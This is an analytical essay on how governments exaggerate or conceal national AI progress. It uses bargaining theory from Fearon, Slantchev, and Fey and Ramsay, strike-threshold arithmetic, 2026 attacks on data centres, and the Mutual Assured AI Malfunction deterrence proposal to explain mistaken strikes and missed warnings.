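# Bluffing, exaggeration and concealment of national AI progress, and the deterrence errors they cause

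## What can a country misrepresent about its AI, and what errors can follow?

A government can exaggerate or conceal its progress in artificial intelligence (AI). For example, a ministry might announce that its laboratory has built a system able to break into any rival's power grid, when the system works only in a staged demonstration. Or the system might work, and the ministry might describe the project as research on medical software. A rival that believes the exaggeration may spend heavily on defences it does not need, give way in an unrelated dispute, or bomb the laboratory. A rival that believes the story about medical software may leave its power grid open to attack.

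Strategists built the vocabulary for such errors around bombers, missiles and nuclear weapons. Some now apply it to AI because they expect the competition to end in superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. They expect superintelligence to bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, find it far from clear that anyone could gain such an advantage, since the holder would have to reduce the expected harm from a rival's retaliation to a bearable level. But they worry that foreign governments may fear the advantage enough to start a war over it, even if nobody could ever have it. If that is right, what a government believes about a rival's AI can matter as much as what the rival has built.

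### The parts of national AI progress, and how far outsiders can see them

A country's progress in AI has at least six parts, and outsiders see them very unevenly.

| Part | What outsiders can see | What they mostly cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model capability (what the best systems can do) | Released models, which anyone can test and rank | Models that a developer uses only in-house |
| Compute (the processing power that trains and runs models) | Buildings, power connections, permits, reported chip sales | How many chips work inside a building, and on what |
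| Algorithms (the methods that turn compute into capability) | Published papers, openly released models | Unpublished training methods |
| Talent | Publications, job moves, emigration | Who works on classified projects |
| Military use | Contracts, budgets, public demonstrations | Which model supports which operation, and how well |
| Economic use | Company revenue, surveys, the outages when a service fails | How much output the AI really adds |

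Compute is the easiest part of a country's AI programme to observe. Analysts often count it in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Much of what they know comes from open-source intelligence, meaning estimates based on public material such as satellite images, permits, company filings and papers. Most data centres stand above ground, are hard to conceal and cannot move, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Outsiders know, for example, that the three supercomputers of Yandex, Russia's counterpart to Google, run on Nvidia's A100 chips. They have a much harder time learning what a given set of chips is computing on a given day.

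Algorithms are the hardest part to see, because a training method can be known to only a few dozen people and leaves nothing for a satellite to photograph. Algorithms also affect what outsiders should conclude from the things they can see. If a laboratory finds a method that produces the same model with half the chips, a rival who has counted its chips correctly will still underestimate it. Model capability is partly visible. When a developer releases a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models existing at a given time), the release shows the least that the developer can do. The developer may have a better model in-house, and outsiders can't tell from the release how much better it is.

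In the United States and China, most of this progress happens in companies. Patell and Guest write that American companies currently seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to build powerful AI, while the government buys from them, for instance through awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The best-known Chinese models come from start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI and from the technology group Alibaba. Signals about national progress are therefore often companies' commercial statements. When Alibaba previewed a model in July 2026 and called it the most powerful in its series, it was addressing customers and investors, but foreign governments could read the statement too.

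Foreign governments do read companies' statements about their AI, and they tend to credit the state with what the company has. A government can therefore face the consequences of a claim that it did not make and may not have checked. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's capabilities as an extension of American state power, according to research by Xiao that Patell and Guest quote. More recently, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of how AI could make it easier to find and weaponise flaws in software.

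### Deterrence, and two kinds of strike

Deterrence means preventing an action by making a rival expect to lose more than it gains. These expectations are easy to get wrong because each state has private information, meaning things it knows about its own strength and resolve that others do not. Words are a poor way to share this information, since a claim such as "Our laboratories lead the world" is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. Theorists call such claims cheap talk. A costly signal is an act that would be too costly for a weaker or less resolved state to copy; Patell and Guest give the example of mobilising troops in a crisis. Releasing a model that beats all others in independent tests comes close to being a costly signal, since a state that lags behind has no such model to release.

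When deterrence fails, a state may launch a preemptive strike because it thinks a rival is about to attack, or a preventive strike to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage, even if no attack is imminent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives two examples of preventive thinking. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to halt its rise, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect similar temptations over AI, and they describe a regime of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

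A government that fears an imminent attack looks for troop movements and fuelled missiles, while one that fears a rival's future advantage acts on a forecast. Forecasts about AI rely in good part on what the rival and its companies say about their own progress. Decisions to strike preventively are therefore more exposed to false signals than decisions to strike preemptively.

Such a government must also estimate, at least roughly, how likely the threat is to be real. Its strike threshold is the probability above which it would rather attack than wait. Patell and Guest separate three things that an adversary of the United States might doubt: that AI can yield a decisive strategic advantage at all, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would use the advantage to threaten other states' survival. A false announcement of a breakthrough mainly affects belief in the second.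 An adversary that strongly doubts the other two may believe the announcement and still stay below its threshold.

### Exaggeration, bluff, concealment, opacity and honest error

Exaggeration is claiming more capability than one has, through statements, displays or selective evidence. A company that publishes the three tests on which its model did best, and leaves out the twenty on which it did badly, exaggerates even if every number it publishes is accurate. A bluff is an exaggeration meant to change what a rival does. For example, a government in a border dispute might show foreign officers an "autonomous" drone swarm that hidden operators are steering.

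Concealment is hiding a capability or programme, by secrecy or by false denial. The Soviet Union concealed the biological weapons programme it continued after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. Opacity is neither confirming nor denying a capability that others suspect, as Israel has long done with nuclear weapons. A government may also be wrong about its own capabilities, for example when a laboratory reports a record score without knowing that the test questions had leaked into the model's training data.

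A bluff differs from other exaggeration in its aim, which outsiders rarely know. A chief executive who oversells a model to investors is not trying to bluff a foreign army, but that army's analysts may draw the same conclusion as if he were. A false claim may be an honest mistake. Distortion can also start in the country assessing its rival, through threat inflation, which means presenting a rival as more dangerous than the available evidence supports. For example, an official who wants a larger budget may pass on the most alarming reading of a foreign announcement.

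### Four errors

A deterrence error is a wrong decision to strike, build up, yield or stay passive, caused by a wrong estimate of a rival. One of the two kinds of misjudgement that cause these errors is a false alarm, which is judging that a threat exists when it does not. A false alarm can lead a country to strike, build up or yield when it should not.

The gravest of these errors is a mistaken strike, an attack on a threat that does not exist. The attacker cannot undo it, and the victim has strong reason to retaliate. An unneeded build-up wastes money and talent on matching a capability that the rival lacks. It may also push the rival into acquiring that capability, which would make the original estimate look correct. In an unneeded concession, a government gives up territory, an ally or a bargaining position to a rival that could not have carried out its threat.

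The fourth error is a missed warning, in which a state fails to see a real threat. The harm may go unnoticed for years. A missed warning can also lead a rival to provoke a state it wrongly believes is weak, because a completely hidden capability cannot deter anyone.

Exaggeration and concealment can each lead to either a false alarm or a missed warning. A government that has caught a rival hiding one programme may no longer be reassured when it finds nothing, and may strike at a second programme that does not exist. Repeated boasts can lead a government to ignore one that is true. Historians can sometimes trace how such errors arose because officials wrote their beliefs down. In Washington the most formal of these records is the National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgement of the United States intelligence agencies on a question. Once the government declassifies an estimate, researchers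 can compare it with what the rival really had.

### Where the United States and China stand

American companies led in AI in the autumn of 2026, but observers disagreed about the margin. An Associated Press report of 15 September, carried by ABC News, said the United States had outpaced China for years in model capabilities and research, but that China was catching up despite American-led restrictions on advanced chips and the machines that make them. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile". The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 third in the world in July, shortly after its release, but newer American models had pushed it down to ninth by mid-September. Rankings don't show the size of the gap, however, and ninth place could mean a lag of weeks or of a year. Observers also dispute what can be inferred from the Chinese models.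 The United States accuses Chinese developers of "industrial-scale distillation", meaning training their models to imitate the capabilities of others. To the extent that this is true, a strong Chinese model is weaker evidence of China's own algorithms than it appears. Russia is far behind both countries. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that a Kremlin-aligned university put Russia's lag at as much as three to five years.

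### Attacks on data centres

Several states have attacked data centres, but the reported motives show that these attacks were very different from the preventive strikes that theorists discuss. In 2024 Ukrainian hackers destroyed data in a Russian data centre with military ties, according to Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers*. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. A third site, in Bahrain, was also damaged.

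Iran gave a military reason for attacking Amazon's data centres. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) cites Iran's Fars News Agency, which said that the Bahrain attack was deliberate and concerned the centres' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026) reports that when Iran hit an Amazon site in Bahrain again on 21 July, it cited Amazon's cloud services for American military intelligence. The American military does run some of its work on AWS, including Claude for certain intelligence functions, but it is doubtful that it used these particular buildings. Georgia Tech cites a legal analysis that says American rules keep government and military data inside the United States or on its bases unless there is special authorisation. Iran may have wanted to punish the Emirates,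 alarm the world economy, or hit what was easy to hit.

UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the United States and Israel also attacked data centres in Tehran linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

The second wave came in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Russia began hitting Ukrainian data centres in late September 2026, saying that Ukrainian military intelligence used them, according to TechRadar's *Russian bot traffic decimated overnight after Ukraine drone strikes* (2026). Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026), an Associated Press report, says Ukraine struck Yandex sites at Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October, followed by a centre of Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, on 14 October and one serving the social network VKontakte on 18 October.

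Most accounts explain the Ukrainian strikes as retaliation. Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă* reports that a senior official familiar with the operation told Politico that Ukraine wanted to show Russia it could respond in kind. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers disrupt services in Russia*, also drawing on Politico, adds that Ukraine aimed to disrupt military planning and communications. *Ukraine's Drone Strikes on Yandex Data Centers Disrupt Russia's Digital Core* (Rivera, 2026) instead reports that Kyiv described the strikes as an effort to dismantle Russian AI infrastructure and raise the economic cost of the war. This is weak evidence of an AI motive, because it comes from a minor news site, while the Politico account comes from an official who knew the operation. Even if Rivera's account is right, Ukraine was striking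 an enemy it had already been fighting for four and a half years, and one that was years behind the leaders in AI.

No attack reported up to mid-November 2026 is known to have been a preventive strike against a rival's AI progress, but attackers' stated motives deserve some caution. Kubo Mačák, an expert on the law of war, told Politico that a data centre is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military operations and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. An attacker who wants to appear lawful therefore has reason to cite current military use, whatever its other aims. The nearest thing to a threat against future AI capacity is Iran's explicit threat to the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, a planned AI complex of American companies. The Council on Foreign Relations says the campus is now reportedly under review.

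The strikes still damaged Russian AI. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that the sites hit in October held about 11% of the country's data-centre capacity and that full repairs could take up to six months. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), which summarises an investigation by T-invariant, reports that all three Yandex supercomputers shut down after soot entered the servers through the cooling system. It adds that replacing the damaged chips would be very slow because of sanctions. The Council on Foreign Relations nevertheless expects the strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race.

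Outsiders struggled to measure even this damage, although the buildings' addresses were public. The companies said little, and Oleg Shakirov, a researcher on cyber policy, told Politico that nobody really knew how large the damage was. When automated traffic from Yandex's networks collapsed, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, suggested that the strikes had reduced bot activity on social media. According to TechRadar, the lost traffic more likely came from programs that index web pages and gather data. Independent researchers found no evidence that the strikes had directly disrupted Russian disinformation campaigns.

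## Why would a rational state lie about its strength, and why can that lead to war?

A government that exaggerates or hides its strength takes a risk, because a rival that misjudges it may start a war that leaves both worse off. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why sensible governments take that risk. James Fearon, a political scientist, assumed that leaders reason well and pursue their country's interests, then asked why two such governments, both knowing they would lose lives and money in a war, do not agree on its likely result and avoid fighting.

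### The bargain that should exist

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a strip of territory. Let x be the share that goes to A, so B keeps 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and otherwise B wins it. Fighting causes losses of cA for A and cB for B, measured in the same units as the prize. On average, war is worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B.

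A prefers any share larger than p − cA to fighting. B prefers peace if A's share is below p + cB, because B then keeps more than it would get from war. Every division between p − cA and p + cB leaves both states better off than war. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, the total the two states would lose by fighting. If A would win with probability 0.4 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, the range runs from 0.3 to 0.5.

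The costs of fighting are measured relative to how much each state values the prize. A low cB can therefore mean either that state B expects few losses or that it cares so much about a province that it would accept heavy casualties to win it.

Fearon's result requires three assumptions. There must be some true probability of victory, even if neither side knows it. Leaders must not prefer an even chance of all or nothing to a guaranteed half of the prize. And the states must be able to divide the prize, if necessary by adding money or concessions on other issues. He considers all three mild, though he names Hitler as a possible exception to the second.

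If the bargaining range nearly always exists, the fact that one side expected to gain from a war doesn't explain why it happened, since that side would have gained more from an agreement. Something must have kept the two sides from finding an agreement or from trusting each other to keep it. Misrepresentation matters mostly because it can keep them from finding one.

### How private information leads to war

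Now suppose B is either strong, so that A would win a war with probability 0.4, or weak, so that A would win with probability 0.7. B knows which it is, but A knows only that the two are equally likely. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

A strong B expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, so it accepts any demand up to 0.5. A weak B expects only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and accepts any demand up to 0.8. (At exactly those limits B is indifferent, and the example assumes that it accepts.)

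| A's demand | If B is strong | If B is weak | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | B accepts, A gets 0.5 | B accepts, A gets 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | B fights, A gets 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | B accepts, A gets 0.8 | 0.55 |
| More than 0.8 | B fights, A gets 0.3 | B fights, A gets 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.45 |

A demands 0.8 because it does better on average that way, and war follows whenever B is strong, which is half the time. A knows the odds and accepts the risk of war for a chance of a much larger share. Demanding 0.8 remains the better choice as long as A puts the chance of a strong B below 0.6. If A had known B's strength, it would have demanded 0.5 from a strong B and 0.8 from a weak one, averaging 0.65 without ever fighting.

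In Fearon's version, state A knows state B's strength but is unsure of B's costs of fighting. He shows that A's best demand still carries some risk of war if A's own costs are low enough.

### Why B cannot simply say that it is strong

A strong B could announce its strength, and A would cut its demand to 0.5 if it believed the announcement. But a weak B would profit from the same announcement, since it would keep 0.5 of the prize instead of 0.2. Because B says the same thing whether it is strong or weak, A learns nothing, still thinks the two equally likely, and demands 0.8. Fearon proves a general form of this for cheap talk. Unless A picks its demands at random, it makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war does not change. The result may not hold for states that repeatedly face each other in similar disputes, because a reputation for honesty then has some value to them.

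The crisis of July 1914 is an example of such disbelief. On 18 July Gottlieb von Jagow, who ran the German foreign office, told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador to Russia that his country would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but Russia would have had good reason to give it even if it had intended to back down.

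States also hide strength. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff gave his country an even chance if it attacked at once. The two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to far more than 1, and Russia refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria because it believed it was in a commanding position. Japan knew more about Russian weaknesses in the region than Russia knew about Japan's reformed army. Japan could not correct Russia's error because Russia had no reason to believe Japanese statements about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have made winning harder.

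Fearon doubts that secrets about strength explain most disagreements about relative strength. If they did, he reasons, leaders in a crisis would sometimes infer from a rival's firmness that its forces were better than they had thought. He knows of no clear case of this, although leaders often revise their view of a rival's resolve in this way. Perhaps analysts who have much the same facts about weapons and tactics reach different conclusions because the subject is complicated. Analysts of AI could disagree for the same reason, even about models that everyone can test.

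### Signals that cost something

States can get round the problem of cheap talk with costly signals. Fearon lists the usual methods: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops in a foreign country, and making public commitments that would hurt leaders politically if they broke them. Theorists distinguish two kinds of cost. A state incurs a sunk cost whatever happens next, as when it buys a weapon. A state ties its hands when it will incur a cost only if it later backs down, as when a president vows on television to defend an ally and would lose votes by failing to.

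Spending alone may not distinguish strong states from weak ones. In the example, a strong B gains nothing by proving its strength, because A's lower demand would leave it with 0.5, the same as it expects from war. Suppose instead that A settles in the middle of the bargaining range once it thinks it knows B's strength. A strong B would then keep 0.6 instead of 0.5, so it would spend up to 0.1 to be believed. But a weak B would spend up to 0.3 to pass for strong, since it would keep 0.6 instead of 0.3. The weak B would therefore be willing to burn more money than the strong one. A useful signal of strength has to be easy for a strong state to send and hard or impossible for a weak one. A large AI budget is a poor signal by that standard, since a laggard can announce one too.

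Tied hands work differently, and a weak state can sometimes exploit them. Suppose B's leaders publicly vow to refuse any demand above 0.5, and would lose more than 0.3 by breaking the vow. Even a weak B would then rather fight than accept such a demand. If B makes this vow whether it is strong or weak, A learns nothing from it about B's strength, but any demand above 0.5 would now lead to war. War is worth 0.45 to A on average, so A settles for 0.5. If B is in fact weak, A has conceded more than it needed to.

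The same vow can backfire. If A had thought there was only a one-in-four chance that B was strong, it would have expected 0.525 from war and refused to settle for 0.5. It might then have fought a weak B that would have accepted a demand of 0.8 if B's leaders had not made the vow. Fearon argues more generally that the signals that best reveal resolve often create a real danger of war, so the same act may reduce a rival's uncertainty and raise the risk of fighting.

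### Why a strong state may pretend to be weak

In the argument so far, a strong state wants its rival to know that it is strong. In the autumn of 1950, China hid its strength instead. American and allied forces under the United Nations had beaten back the North Korean invasion of South Korea, and Washington had to decide whether to go on into the north and unify the country. China wanted to prevent this, but *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) describes how little China did to make its threats believable. It published propaganda, sent messages through a diplomatic channel that it knew the Americans distrusted, and let a few "volunteers" be seen in North Korea.

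Meanwhile China secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers across the border. They marched over mountain roads and hid by day. Officers could shoot any man who moved when an aircraft appeared. In late November the American command, which had more than 440,000 troops, still estimated that it faced no more than about 70,000 Chinese. On 24 November General Douglas MacArthur began an offensive that he expected to end the war by Christmas, and a mass Chinese counterattack defeated it.

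The strategist Thomas Schelling found China's secrecy hard to explain, because an open entry in force might have stopped the advance without a second war. Slantchev argues that if China had displayed its forces and failed to deter, American aircraft could have attacked the exposed columns and Washington could have sent more forces. China therefore had reason to look strong while it was still bargaining, but to look weak if it would have to fight anyway.

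In Slantchev's model, one state makes a demand, and its opponent either accepts it or goes to war. The opponent can mobilise extra forces before fighting, but this is costly and worthwhile only against a strong enemy. It judges the enemy's strength from the size of the demand. A weak state always makes a modest demand, while a strong one sometimes makes a large demand, which reveals its strength, and sometimes makes the same modest demand as a weak state. A strong state that makes the modest demand settles for less than it could have got if the opponent accepts, but faces an unprepared opponent if the opponent refuses.

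Slides by Slantchev (2008) give a numerical example for an earlier version of the model. In it, a strong state can demand either 0.91 or 0.45 of the prize. The opponent refuses the large demand 70% of the time and then fights hard, so the war is worth only 0.20 to the strong state. The opponent refuses the modest demand 27% of the time and fights with less effort, which raises the value of the war to 0.31. Either demand brings the strong state about 0.41 on average. In the solution Slantchev picks, the strong state feigns weakness 30% of the time.

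American officials took the lack of visible preparations as a sign that China would stay out. If Slantchev is right, this was weaker evidence than they assumed, since some strong states choose to hide their preparations. But as surprise becomes more damaging, opponents begin to arm as a precaution, and Slantchev finds that strong states then pretend to be weak less often.

The model shows that a deterring state could rationally behave as China did, but not that Chinese leaders reasoned this way. Some scholars argue that the Chinese threats were believable and that Washington wrongly dismissed them. Others argue that China wanted the war, in which case its secrecy was ordinary military prudence. Slantchev rejects both readings.

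A state with an AI system that finds flaws in a rival's software would face a similar choice. It could demonstrate the system to win a concession, but the rival would then look for the flaws and repair them.

### Does the result depend on who makes the offer?

In the worked example, A can make one demand and then stop talking. In real crises, states can also make counteroffers, call in mediators, or break off talks and return. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, asked which conclusions hold under every possible procedure, provided that either state can always reject a settlement and fight. They used a theorem called the revelation principle, which implies that whatever states achieve under a complicated procedure, they could also achieve under a simple one in which each reports its private information and has no reason to lie. If no truthful procedure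 always keeps the peace, then no procedure does.

In Fey and Ramsay's analysis, the risk of war depends on what the states are unsure of. If they agree on each side's chance of winning and are unsure only of each other's costs or resolve, a peaceful procedure always exists. If A's chance of winning is p, an arbitrator could offer A the share p and B the share 1 − p, and both would accept. But a determined state would then get no more than a half-hearted one. Fey and Ramsay prove that any procedure that gives a state a better result for having more resolve carries some risk of war.

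Uncertainty about strength is harder to deal with. A procedure that always kept the peace would have to treat a strong and a weak B alike, because otherwise the weak one would imitate the strong one. In the example, a strong B insists on at least 0.5, so A can have at most 0.5 without war. A expects 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45 from war, so an arbitrator could prevent war entirely by giving A a fixed share between 0.45 and 0.5. War happens because A is free to issue an ultimatum instead.

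If the cost of war is halved to 0.05 for each side, A expects 0.5 from fighting, while a strong B will let it have no more than 0.45. No fixed share satisfies both, and no procedure can guarantee peace. In this example, a procedure can guarantee peace only if the two sides' costs total at least 0.15, which is A's average chance of winning (0.55) minus its chance against a strong B (0.40). With an ultimatum and equal costs, war remains possible until the total reaches 0.3. Negotiating procedures can therefore prevent some wars that private information would otherwise cause, but only when fighting is costly enough. Fey and Ramsay add that a rich third party could make up the difference with a subsidy.

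Rivals in AI are unsure of each other's strength, which makes it harder to find a procedure that would settle their disputes peacefully. Such a procedure is possible when the losses from war are large relative to the prize, and a war between nuclear powers would cause losses far greater than most prizes are worth. But a government that believed its survival was at stake might think even a terrible war worth fighting.

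### When the two sides know everything and still fight

Fearon's second cause of war, which he calls a commitment problem, can occur without secrets. Two states may both know of a bargain they prefer to war but be unable to make it, because one of them will have reason to break it later.

Suppose A and B divide the prize twice, once this year and once next year, and the winner of a war fought this year takes everything both times. Both sides know that A would win a war with probability 0.4 this year and, because of a new weapon, 0.9 next year. A war still costs each of them 0.1. If B attacks now, it expects 0.6 in each year minus the single cost of 0.1, or 1.1 in total. If it waits, A can demand the entire prize next year, because a war would then be worth nothing to B (0.1 − 0.1). The most A can offer for peace is the whole prize this year, which is worth 1.0, so B attacks.

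Both would do better if B took 0.6 in each year, which would give B 1.2 in total and A 0.8 instead of the 0.7 it expects from war. But A will be able to take everything next year, and no court or police force can hold it to a promise to leave B 0.6. Fearon's full model has infinitely many periods. In it, B attacks when δp2 − p1 is greater than cB(1 − δ)², where p1 and p2 are A's chances of winning before and after the shift, and δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that states give to the next period. Roughly, B attacks when the power it expects to lose is large compared with the damage a war would do to it. Fear of the terms it will have to accept in peacetime is enough to make B attack, even if it does not fear an invasion.

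A large advantage to striking first causes a related problem. If A would win with probability 0.5 by attacking first and 0.3 by waiting for B's attack, the range of shares for A that both sides would accept shrinks from between 0.3 and 0.5 to a single point, 0.4, because each side needs a bigger share to forgo attacking first.

The commitment problem fits a race for advanced AI better than the information problem does, at least if the race leads where some strategists expect. Nobody could hold a state with a decisive strategic advantage to promises it made before it had one, so a rival might believe everything the leader says about its present intentions and still prefer to act early. Patell and Guest nevertheless treat the matter partly as an information problem. They adapt the signalling games of Fearon and others so that State A privately knows whether it would violate State B's sovereignty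 once it had the advantage. B sees whatever signal of restraint A sends and then decides whether to start a preventive conflict. B could learn something from such a signal if some governments would hold back even when nobody could stop them. If every government would use the power once it had it, which is closer to Fearon's reasoning, B would learn little from evidence of good intentions today. Fearon's own remedy is for the rising state to give away or limit some of the sources of its new strength.

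False claims about AI progress affect the commitment problem by changing how strong a rival expects the other state to become. In the two-year example, B attacks only if it expects A's chance of winning to rise above 0.8. Suppose A's new weapon would actually raise it to 0.7. Peace is possible because A could give B the whole prize this year and 0.2 next year, a total of 1.2, which is more than the 1.1 B expects from war. But if A claims its chance will be 0.9, hoping for a better deal, and B believes it, B attacks. A could try to retract the claim, but B could not rely on the retraction, because a state that really was about to reach 0.9 would also deny it. B's strike threshold is how sure it must be of A's coming strength before it attacks.

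History gives some reason not to expect preventive wars too readily. The historian A. J. P. Taylor held that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive one, but Fearon is more cautious about 1914, the case he examines. German leaders feared Russia's growing army, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way. Their fear made them more willing to take risks, but it probably would not have caused the war alone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that states would fight a preventive war over AI, because policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and little concrete evidence of it, and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Neither a leader's boasts about a coming breakthrough nor an accurate warning would alarm officials who think that way.

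## How does a false signal become a mistaken strike?

Officials will only consider a strike over superintelligence if they take it seriously, and they then have to decide how likely a threat must be before they attack. Let C be the harm from a strike, including lost aircraft and diplomatic damage, and let L be the harm from ignoring a real threat. Suppose a strike always removes the threat. If p is the probability that the threat is real, the average harm from waiting is pL, while the harm from striking is C whether or not the threat is real. Striking is the better choice when pL is greater than C, or when p is greater than the strike threshold, C/L.

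If ignoring a real threat would be ten times as bad as a strike (L = 10C), the threshold for striking is a 10% chance that the threat is real. A government would then attack even if it thought there was an 85% chance that its rival was harmless. If ignoring the threat would be fifty times as bad, the threshold would fall to 2%. A false claim such as "we are close" can therefore make a strike more likely by raising p, the estimated probability that the threat is real, and one such as "whoever gets there first will rule the world" can do so by raising L, the estimated loss from ignoring it.

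### When a rival claims to be close

Take a government with a threshold of 10% that sees a 5% chance that its rival is close to superintelligence. The rival then announces that it is close. Suppose 90% of rivals who really are close would say so. The effect of the announcement depends on how many distant rivals would say the same. If 10% of them would, the chance that the claim is true is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.32,

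and the government strikes. If 60% of distant rivals would say it, the same calculation gives 7%, and the government waits. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 such cases, 50 of which involve a rival who really is close.

| Share of distant rivals who claim to be close | True claims | False claims | Estimate after a claim | Government's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 95 | 32% | Strikes |
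| 40% | 45 | 380 | 11% | Strikes |
| 60% | 45 | 570 | 7% | Waits |

A single bluff is most dangerous when bluffs are rare, because a claim then raises the estimate to 32%, enough for even a government with a 30% threshold to strike. But the total number of mistaken strikes rises as bluffing spreads, from 95 to 380 in the table. Once more than about 43% of distant rivals bluff, a claim no longer raises the estimate above 10%, the level at which this government would strike. The government then stops striking, but it also ignores the 45 true claims.

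The government in the first row reasons correctly. With a 32% chance that the rival is dangerous, its expected loss is 3.2C if it waits and C if it strikes. Yet about two in three of its strikes hit a harmless rival. Better analysts could prevent those strikes only with better evidence.

### When a rival shows nothing

Now suppose the government starts with an estimate of 15%, which is above its threshold, so it will strike unless it finds reassurance. It looks for signs of a secret project, such as an unexplained data centre or leading researchers who stop publishing. These signs also appear in 10% of harmless cases.

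If close projects show such signs 90% of the time, finding none lowers the estimated chance of a close project to about 2%. If they hide so well that they show signs only 20% of the time, finding none lowers it only to about 14%, and the government strikes anyway. In this example, finding no signs prevents a strike only if the search would catch more than about 43% of close projects.

Good concealment protects a project from a government that isn't suspicious. If the government starts with a 5% estimate that a project exists, finding nothing lowers it to about 4.5%, and the government stays passive even if the project is real. The same concealment fails against a government that already suspects a project. It also endangers countries with nothing to hide, because they can't show that an empty search means there is no project.

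### Failed strikes, retaliation and delay

A real strike may fail. If it removes the threat only half the time, it saves half of L on average, and the threshold doubles to 20%. The threshold is also 20% for a strike that always delays the rival but never stops it, if the delay is worth half of L.

The victim may also retaliate. Suppose an attack on a nuclear-armed rival carries a 50% chance of a nuclear war with a loss of L. The expected loss from the strike rises from C to 6C, and the probability needed to justify it rises to 60%. Neither the 32% estimate nor the 14% estimate would justify an attack.

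The example also assumes that the government must choose at once. Suppose instead that it could learn the truth by waiting a month, with a 10% chance that a rival who really is close would finish in that time. Striking now would then make sense only if the government thought the rival was more than about 53% likely to be close. If the chance of finishing were 50%, the threshold would be about 18%. A bluff is therefore more dangerous when governments expect progress to be sudden, and waiting helps only if they can learn something while they wait.

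### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want MAIM to turn the temptation to strike into stable deterrence. They expect no great power to let a rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence. Each would spy on its rivals' projects and covertly sabotage any that looked threatening. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, and eventually to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. If each side knows that the other will do this, neither gains by racing. They also want states to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to agree on ways to inspect each other's projects.

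In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, it acts before a rival's AI project succeeds, based on its own judgement of how close the project is. It therefore needs a red line, a point in AI development that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks has suggested "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no human involvement and each generation designs the next. He expects this to take months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it.

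### Whether states can see the red line

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, doubts that states would notice a rival's progress in time. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that chips, computing power and data centres are poor measures of progress because better algorithms can replace some of them. For example, DeepSeek trained its R1 model with much less infrastructure than American frontier models needed, and the model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025. He adds that progress may come in bursts too quick for spies to follow, and that it happens in many laboratories at once. Spying can also raise tensions, since an agent who checks on a rival's progress can steal its methods too.

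Arnold expects harmless projects to show alarming signs often and dangerous ones to show few. In one of his hypothetical cases, Washington sees China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotages what turns out to be a national cloud-computing service. In another, American agencies miss a new model design and China reaches superintelligence first.

Arnold also expects a state to spread disinformation that understates its progress. China, for instance, might release false reports to make the United States think China was further behind than it was. He considers this rational, since a rival has no reason to sabotage a state that appears to be behind, but also destabilising, especially if the rival discovers the deception.

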